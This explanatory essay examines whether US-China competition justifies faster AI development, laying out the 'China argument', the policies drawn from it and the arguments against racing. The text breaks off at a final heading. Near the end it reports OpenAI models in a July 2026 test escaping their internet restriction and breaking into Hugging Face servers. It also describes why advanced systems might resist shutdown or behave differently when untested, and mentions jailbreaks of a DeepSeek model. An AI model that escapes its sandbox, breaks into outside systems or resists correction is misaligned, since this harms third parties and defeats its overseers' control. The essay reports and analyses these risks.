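# Does US-China AI competition justify faster development? Racing, entanglement and mutual dependence

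## What the China argument claims

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and competition between the two countries has shaped American debate about AI regulation since about 2017. The China argument is that the United States must not slow AI development, or must speed it up, because China would otherwise get ahead. People tend to make this argument when somebody proposes a limit on AI. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down jointly and concentrate on safety, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Three days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive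 edge* (2026), he also thought that AI companies could regulate themselves and rejected an international agency to regulate them.

### The five premises

Johnson gave a conclusion and one reason for it. Mateusz, who analyzed the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, observed that its advocates usually argue about whether to race and leave the earlier steps unstated. With those steps written out, the argument looks like this:

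1. Powerful AI gives its first holder large advantages over everyone else.
2. China is trying to get it.
3. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
4. Slowing down would cost the United States its lead.
5. The added danger of moving fast is smaller than the loss from falling behind.

A lead, here, is how far one country's best models are ahead, in months or in points on a capability index.

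The advantage in the first premise could range from a few good years for exporters to control of the world. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers expect this to happen. Their argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The country with the better AI would then also improve it faster, so a lead of a few months would grow. That country could use its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation or missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence.

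Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes a milder claim. It describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line, in which a lead of 12 to 24 months would still be very valuable. This claim is easier to believe, but it is a weaker argument for faster development. If the advantage lasts only as long as the lead, a country that falls behind can catch up again, so it is harder to justify taking large risks to avoid falling behind.

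The second premise supports the argument only if China is pursuing what the first premise describes. China's government plainly wants to lead in AI, but it is much less clear that it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people do, or the superhuman systems that might follow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's broadest plan for the technology, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have said they are pursuing AGI, and China's newest five-year plan mentions exploring paths toward it.

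The third premise is about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a lead. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The company cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. Many people who reject the rest of the argument accept this premise.

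The fourth premise depends on what "slowing down" means. The phrase could describe a moratorium on new models or a law that makes large companies publish a safety policy, and the downsides of these differ greatly. It also depends on whether China slows down too. The Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that both countries pause and the other keeps asking what happens when only America does. The premise also rests on the assumption that China's pace does not depend on America's. According to Mateusz, racing advocates often put this as a prediction that China would race anyway.

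The fifth premise is harder to defend the stronger the version of the first premise one accepts. An AI that could disarm a nuclear power would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect a decisive strategic advantage assume that the operators will stay in control. Others who make similar forecasts without that assumption expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment, whichever country builds such an AI first. President Donald Trump, who has called such warnings "a hoax", can easily accept the fifth premise. But he then needs a more ordinary reason, such as economic growth or conventional military uses, to think that AI settles which country wins.

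### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers in many small steps. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and code. Later rounds of training reward it for helpful answers and correct solutions to problems.

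The process needs compute, data, methods and people. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Data is what the model learns from. Methods range from the model's design to techniques that get more ability out of the same chips, and finding them takes skilled researchers.

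Anthropic ranks compute as the most important factor, partly because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which require chips. The company has an interest in making this claim, since it wants Washington to restrict its Chinese competitors' chip supply. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, whose author doesn't sell AI models, also holds that a model's quality depends mainly on compute.

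Governments can control physical inputs such as chips far better than they can control methods. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but methods spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs, and spies can steal them. The part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's published work, products, staff or secrets is called leakage. Export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology abroad, work mostly on physical inputs.

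Distillation, a form of leakage that doesn't require espionage, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A lab sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the lab some of the work of discovering how to get such answers, though it still needs chips and a reasonable model to start from. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

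Most Chinese labs release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing the safeguards. Francis (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the summer of 2026 and which performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable model. American firms use such models too, and The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) names Airbnb and Coinbase. The weights are free, but users still have to pay for computing power. K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that it runs on cloud chips made almost entirely by American companies.

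### Three policies from the same premises

People draw three different policies from the China argument, and they do not always notice that these are different.

One use of the China argument is to justify removing regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, writing that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a task force to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department found onerous. Trump's complaint that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with is the only one of his three that has much to do with speed. The other two are that some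 state laws force ideological bias into models and that some reach beyond state borders.

Another is to refuse any pause, which was Johnson's point. This differs from deregulation, because a person can support mandatory safety tests and still think a moratorium would give China the lead.

The remaining policy is to deny China chips and access to models. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Here the China argument supports more regulation, which burdens American companies that want to sell to China.

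These policies conflicted within a single week. On December 8, 2025, three days before he signed the order about winning the race, Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, as Boak reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* (2025). The H200 was not Nvidia's best product, but companies use it to develop AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump concluded that the risk was modest because the Chinese company Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei.

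David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, openly opposed safety rules because China would not adopt them, while also favoring chip sales to China. Astral Codex Ten calls this plainly inconsistent, arguing that chip exports would shrink the American lead far more than any safety law under discussion. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, so he counts Chinese AI on American chips as a partial victory that also keeps money away from Huawei. His position is coherent if the lead that matters is market share, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that the first holder of powerful AI gains a large advantage over everyone else, since chips are the main thing China lacks for building it.

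Amodei wants to deny China chips and also to slow frontier AI development, but not so much that China catches up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). So in September 2026 neither Amodei, who asked for a slowdown, nor the politicians who refused one would accept losing the lead over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who concluded that the two camps shared the aim of containing China. Qi wrote for the *Global Times*, which is state-run and has its own reasons to say this, but the experts were right that both sides started from the same concern.

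### From the 2017 plan to the pacing debate

American worry about an AI race dates from July 2017, when China's State Council issued a national AI plan. In DigiChina's translation, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the council aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" in three steps: keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The council also admitted that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and enough top researchers, and it wanted the means to assess and control AI's safety by 2025. It presented the plan partly as a response to other developed countries, which had already made AI a national strategy.

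The argument against regulation followed within a year. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer, which considers the race story overstated, also retells a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

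In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. At that time, most people who spoke of AI competition with China meant a familiar economic and military competition. Mateusz dates the change to 2024, when Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published essays that presented AI as a route to lasting superiority. That year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain lasting superiority. Also in 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing,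 warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead.

In January 2025, on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model strong enough to alarm Washington. Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order. Amodei responded to R1 with an essay, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that called for stricter export controls and argued that American companies must have better models than Chinese ones. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted the case for fewer domestic rules and opened by declaring a race for "global dominance".

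Kimi K3 restarted the dispute a year later. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft", according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). By September the subject was pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for pacing, and Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

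### Where the three main views part

People who want to go faster accept the five premises, or enough of them, and expect China to push ahead whatever Washington does. Opponents of racing mostly attack the first premise or the last. Some doubt that there is a prize to win. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either country will break away, because Chinese labs follow so closely, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner takes all. Others believe in the prize but think that losing control of AI is the greater danger, or fear a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. A third group sees the two countries as entangled, meaning that one side's speed or supplies depend on what the other does. If Chinese labs learn from American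 models and train on American chips, then faster American progress also speeds up China, and an American slowdown might slow both. The strength of this link is disputed. Brookings holds that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own.

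## The case for going faster

People who want the United States to develop AI faster care most about which country gets powerful AI first. They think this matters because of military power, economic growth, the political values built into the leading systems, and the chance that AI will soon speed up its own development.

### Military power

The military argument begins with software. Banks, power grids and armies run on programs that contain undiscovered flaws, and an attacker who finds one can use it to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself and combine several into an attack. Firefox's developers used it, and that month fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical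 American infrastructure.

Being first matters here because whoever finds a flaw can exploit it or repair it, and once users have installed the repair, a rival who finds the flaw later gains nothing. So even a lead of a few months can do lasting good if defenders use the time. This is the best-supported part of the military argument because it concerns a model that already exists, although the Firefox figures come from the company that sells the model.

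The two countries are also competing over military AI. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists hope AI will let their forces catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it, and the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), has similar ambitions. Its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered seven AI projects in a January 2026 memo. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings elite combat units together with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. The goal of another, Open Arsenal, is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".

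Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would become a lead in most military technology. This forecast is less certain, because armies still have to manufacture and test what researchers design, and AI may speed up those steps much less.

### Economic growth

In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In *AI Race*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch answered that the United States could lose its economic advantage over China if it paused, and that economic advantages win long wars. Their main evidence is the Second World War. German and Japanese forces were better than their opponents in the early years, but the Allies had larger economies and eventually outproduced them. The United States could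 build tanks and planes quickly because it already had a large car industry. Prasad and Welch think AI could help in the same way, since a country that uses it to improve factories, logistics and research in peacetime can produce more in wartime.

They warn that if China develops economically transformative AI first, the difference in GDP could grow exponentially. Suppose two economies start at the same size and AI raises growth in one of them from 3 to 10 percent a year. After ten years that economy is almost twice as large as the other, but only if the slower country goes without the technology for the whole decade. If it gets the same AI after two years and then grows just as fast, the difference stays at about 14 percent. With a delay of six months, it would be about 3 percent. That is still a lot of money, but it is far smaller than the economic gap between the Allies and the Axis in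 World War II.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) bases its case more on market position. Trump's advisers predicted that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. They wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software to keep them from depending on Chinese technology. They also thought that large organizations' slow adoption of AI often held the economy back more than a shortage of models did. Slow adoption is a good reason to put AI to use faster, but a much weaker reason to build more powerful models faster.

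### Political values

Developers decide which requests a model refuses and how it answers political questions, and those decisions affect everyone who uses it. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this remark to dispute the thinking behind it. The White House was particularly worried about open-weight models, which could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It wanted the leading ones to rest on American values, and it told a federal testing center to check Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress to support more American open models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

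Anthropic is more concerned with what governments do with AI than with what chatbots tell people. It fears automated repression inside China, and it points to Chinese exports of surveillance technology, which have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. It also expects the country that builds the leading systems to have the most influence on international rules for AI.

An American lead would help more with rules and exports than with repression inside China. A government can watch and censor its citizens with a model that is a year or two behind the best one, so a lead would delay this but not prevent it. The best model also does not always spread furthest. Anthropic acknowledges that China could gain the advantage with slightly worse but cheap, subsidized systems if it adopts them faster at home and sells them more widely abroad.

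### AI that speeds up AI research

If a lead lasts only a few months, most of these benefits are modest. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a short lead could become a long one. According to Anthropic, having more chips already lets a lab run more experiments and develop better training methods. As models do more of the research, the lab with the best model also has an advantage in developing the next one.

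A lead over China could be measured in time or in capability. Suppose that some measure of ability doubles every twelve months and that China is six months behind. American models are then about 1.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI research cuts the doubling time to three months in both countries and China stays six months behind, American models become four times as capable, and more can happen in the six months China needs to catch up to today's American level.

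The lead will also grow in months only if American progress speeds up more than Chinese progress. Anthropic expects this because American labs have far more compute. But then the lead depends on the difference in chips, and the US can widen it by restricting China's supply as well as by building more at home.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. Most technologies run into diminishing returns, and the two expect AI to become limited by chips, industrial capacity and electricity. China is adding power plants very quickly. If they are right, China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. People who do expect a lasting lead have the strongest reason to care about being a few months ahead, but they are also counting on AI systems to design their successors faster than human researchers may be able to check.

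### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, brings these arguments together in more detail than any government document does. The company expects transformative AI, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by 2028. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he compared it to ten million people appearing, each able to do Nobel-level work in any field. The paper describes competition on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable while its economy changes. It treats capability as the most important.

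In the first scenario, Washington has acted against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers, and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. If an American lab makes an advance in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview, China gets nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies set the rules for the technology and repair their software. Chinese AI companies sell to hardly anyone except a few autocracies. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, and it gives Washington leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on AI safety.

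In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China puts them to use faster than America does. Its hackers have gained more access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centers running on older Chinese chips spread through poorer countries. China can spare these chips because its own companies get American ones by license, by smuggling or through data centers abroad.

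The paper's introduction says that in this second future Chinese firms catch up with and even overtake America, but in the detailed version they stay a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026, so the bad scenario is roughly the present gap, continued into a period when the models can do much more. This makes it quite plausible. It also means that Anthropic thinks America's present lead is too small, and so asks for more than most people who use the China argument. Johnson, for example, wanted America to keep its lead.

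The company wants a larger lead partly for safety. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, it argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese labs already take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. The federal testing center found that when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

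These numbers are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that close competition with China makes American labs less careful, which the argument depends on. The prediction about governments has better support, since Johnson and others cite China when they reject restrictions. But American labs also compete with one another, and a two-year lead over China would not change that.

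Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and support for American AI exports, all of which would be good for its business. These policies don't require American labs to train more powerful models sooner, although the company does want democracies to adopt AI faster.

### A race without a finish line

Prasad and Welch distinguish between definite and indefinite races. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a finish line and a permanent result, and it doesn't matter who was ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no end, and competitors can make up lost ground, but being ahead matters at every moment. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. After Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, each country could respond to the other by building more ships, and neither gained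 a permanent advantage.

They consider AI a race with no definite end. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but hopes to "lock in" a lead. The White House compared AI to the space race, which did have a finish line of sorts.

Prasad and Welch argue that falling behind China for a year could be dangerous even if the United States could catch up later. Their reason is "temporal claustrophobia", a term from Nick Mulder of Cornell University for the now-or-never pressure that leaders feel when they expect their position to get worse. If Xi Jinping believed that China had drawn level with the United States but would soon fall back, he might attack Taiwan while he had the chance. Prasad and Welch argue that the way to prevent this is to make sure China never draws level.

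Mulder's own examples complicate this. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become more dependent on America. Some Chinese Nationalists were ready to fight Japan in 1937 because they expected it to get stronger every year. Both groups expected their position to worsen, and Chinese leaders who saw the American lead grow from a few months to two years might well expect the same. The essay therefore makes a better case for a steady lead than for the rapidly growing one in Anthropic's first scenario.

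Prasad and Welch, who want America to increase its lead, also make an exception if "existential safety concerns" about AI become overwhelming. They don't explain how to tell when that has happened. By September 2026, the heads of several leading labs thought the concerns were serious enough to justify slowing down.

### The government's version

The Trump administration relies mostly on the military and economic grounds, and it draws a simpler conclusion from them than Anthropic does. In the AI Action Plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan mainly recommends removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centers and power plants, and getting companies and agencies to use AI sooner. It also recommends tighter chip controls.

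The plan takes safety more seriously than its slogans suggest. It acknowledges that even experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends research into how models work and how to control them, along with tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But the main reason it gives for this research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, and it does not propose delaying any model until the research is finished.

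Hegseth went further in his January memo to the Department of War, where he wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He was writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt commercial models. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that could waive any requirement not written into law. In a speech he listed obstacles in testing and evaluation among the barriers he was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His memo contains no estimate of either risk. It may be reasonable to accept some errors in software that helps plan a campaign, but we can infer little from that about how fast companies should build systems that might escape human control.

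By June 2026, Bessent had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further, saying that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). By that reasoning, no safety measure that slows AI development at all would be worth the delay.

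When Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, Trump conceded that some regulation might be necessary but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Johnson first wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and a meeting with industry leaders, but two days later he told Reuters and other reporters that the companies could regulate themselves.

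Vance and Sacks questioned the companies' motives. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance compared their requests for regulation to a "Trojan horse". Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was to agree among themselves not to build it. It's fair to ask why companies keep building products they consider dangerous. One reason is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, which is why Amodei asked for a joint slowdown and for rules that bind everyone.

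The administration has accepted some safety measures that don't slow American companies down. Bessent insisted in September that AI labs remain responsible for harm their products cause. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in November that Washington and Beijing would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. But Trump's position on pace didn't change. He said America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. On this view, America should hurry if its lead is small and carry on if it's large, so it's hard to see what size of lead would justify slowing down.

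### A lead as time to spend

Amodei wants the lead for a different purpose, which is to give American labs the time he thinks they need to make their systems safe. In his ChinaTalk interview, he agreed with opponents of regulation that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down. But if America were two years ahead, he said, it might use six months of that lead for safety work and still be in front. He admitted that this plan might not work.

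The size of the lead is crucial. A six-month delay would leave 18 months of a 24-month lead. It would reduce a 12-month lead to six months, which is close to the gap in Anthropic's bad scenario, and eliminate a six-month lead. This best explains why Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. The calculation assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their pace during an American delay. If their progress depends partly on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would shrink by less.

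Amodei pointed out that a country can get such a lead by speeding itself up or by holding its rival back, and he expected that America would have to do some of both. But the lead is supposed to provide time for safety work, and a lab that rushes to get two years ahead does less of that work on the way. Export controls don't have this drawback, so he preferred to rely on them.

This version of the China argument therefore supports keeping an advantage rather than going as fast as possible. A government that accepted it would restrict chips and protect American models from theft and distillation. It could then require safety tests, or even a delay of several months, if enough of the lead remained. It would have no reason to oppose a law that delays companies by a few weeks. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown fits this reasoning, because he also asked for tighter chip controls. Qi reported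 that he still described China's possible refusal to slow down as the "toughest dilemma".

The plan also needs somebody to decide when to use the lead. Amodei would use it for months of testing, but the same lead deters China, attracts allies and gives Washington leverage in the first 2028 scenario, so there will always be a reason to put the testing off. Individual companies can't make the decision alone, because each has American competitors. Amodei argued in 2025 that Western companies, unlike the United States and China, can all be put under the same law. Congress would have to pass that law, and Johnson saw no need for the government to tell companies to slow down.

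## The case against racing

Opponents of racing can accept that an American lead is useful. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who set out many of the objections in May 2026, value it as they would a lead in any other global industry. Governments weigh the benefits of new drugs, cars and power plants against their possible harms, and Arbel and Tokson want the United States to treat AI the same way. They complain that talk of a race shuts down this weighing, because only finishing first counts in a race.

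### What would count as winning

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no clear end, unlike the space race, which ended when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. Countries keep adding military capabilities, and in the past new weapons have spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them. "Winning" could therefore mean either staying ahead until China catches up or using a temporary lead to make sure it never does. The second would require the United States to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. They call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination and think that officials who have one in mind should tell the public.

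According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect a decisive strategic advantage believe that its holder could stop every other country's AI program, by threats or by force. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a milder plan, in which Washington would wait until Beijing could see that it was going to lose, then offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. But China would take this deal only because it feared the alternative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the plan requires China to wait quietly while America builds the system that would defeat it.

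The best reply is that a race can matter without a finish line. Anthropic's policy paper rejects the idea of a finish line, and so do Prasad and Welch, who want America to go faster. A country that repairs its software a year before its rival can attack it gains a lasting benefit from a temporary lead. So the objection is strong against people who promise "global dominance" but much weaker against people who want to stay 12 to 24 months ahead. It still removes the case for giving speed absolute priority, as politicians do. If each month of lead has a limited value, Congress can weigh a three-week delay from a safety rule against what the rule achieves.

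Recursive self-improvement is a harder case, since it might let the leader stay ahead for good. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, but other critics are less sure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called the race story "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a book chapter. Yet in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. The race might therefore have a lasting winner, though nobody knows how advanced AI would have to be for that to happen.

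Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first country to get ahead would keep its customers. Social networks keep their users partly because everyone else is already there, but this effect is weak for AI models. Users can easily switch to a cheaper model, many care more about price or speed than capability, and the labs change places in the rankings from month to month. They admit that there are strong arguments on both sides. One argument on the other side is that the White House wants to sell allies chips and software along with the models, and a country that has built its data centers around one supplier can't easily replace them. But this argument supports exporting more data centers, and only weakly supports training frontier models faster.

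### How talk of a race can start one

Arbel and Tokson think American talk of a race creates a security dilemma, because each government can see what the other is building but can't be sure why. When US leaders announce a race and spend accordingly, Chinese leaders see a hostile buildup and respond. US leaders then cite that response as proof that the race is real.

Some of the history fits. China's State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by pointing to other countries' AI strategies, and Americans have used that plan as evidence of a race ever since. Transformer also describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but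 it shows how American slogans might weaken the people in China whom Washington should want to succeed.

The worst result would be a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments could therefore both expect to win. Either might also fear that the other's AI would soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and might attack early in a crisis rather than risk losing them. A weaker state could let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Taiwan is the most likely place for a crisis, since China claims the island, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

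The same three scholars give good reasons to doubt that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI program. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects that simple countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks and would be hard to disable by hacking. But a country could still make a terrible decision in a crisis if it mistakenly believed it was vulnerable.

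A supporter of racing can answer that a security dilemma arises between states that mainly want to be safe, and that if China wants to lead in AI whatever Washington does, American restraint gains nothing. The timing of China's plans partly supports this. The State Council set its goal for 2030 in July 2017, when American politicians had barely begun to talk about an AI race, so their talk can't have caused it. It may have affected how quickly and how secretly China pursues the goal, but nobody has measured that. Even if America didn't create the whole rivalry, critics need only show that some American behavior makes it worse for little benefit. Dropping the word "dominance" from official plans, for example, would not slow AI training.

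### A danger that both countries share

If people lose control of a superintelligent AI, it will hardly matter which country built it. Rendall and colleagues consider this the gravest of the three risks in their title. (The other two are that America loses the race and that the race causes a war.)

The danger comes from the way developers train these systems. They reward behavior they like but learn little about why the system behaved that way, because many different aims could produce the same good behavior in training. The system may then act differently in new situations, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it. Whatever its aim, more resources will usually help it succeed, and being switched off will almost always hinder it. So a very capable system might resist its makers without being conscious or hating anyone. Stephen Hawking compared people facing such a system to ants whose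 hill is on the site of a planned reservoir.

Some evidence comes from existing models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test but did not allow them direct access to the internet. The models got online anyway, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong (2026), *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, compares them to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The models seem to have been pursuing a good result rather than power, but they broke a rule to get it and harmed an outsider in the process.

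Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The same paper quotes a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

A race would make the problem worse by leaving less time for safety research and by making joint research with China harder. It could also make officials willing to take different risks. Some Americans said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that similar reasoning could lead governments to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Accepting that risk may be a mistake even for someone who greatly fears a Chinese lead. If losing control would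 be ten times as bad as falling behind China, hurrying would have to improve the odds of staying ahead by ten percentage points to offset each point it added to the risk of losing control.

Aschenbrenner saw the same danger but drew the opposite conclusion. Like Amodei, he wanted America to have a lead that it could use to work on safety. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants America to stop alone, since the danger would remain and a less careful developer might take the lead. But it assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also note that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in America as well as one in China.

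The shared danger is therefore a better argument for making both countries' AI safer than for one of them pausing. No government gains when its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could likewise share AI safety methods with China while competing in everything else.

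### Who gains from the argument

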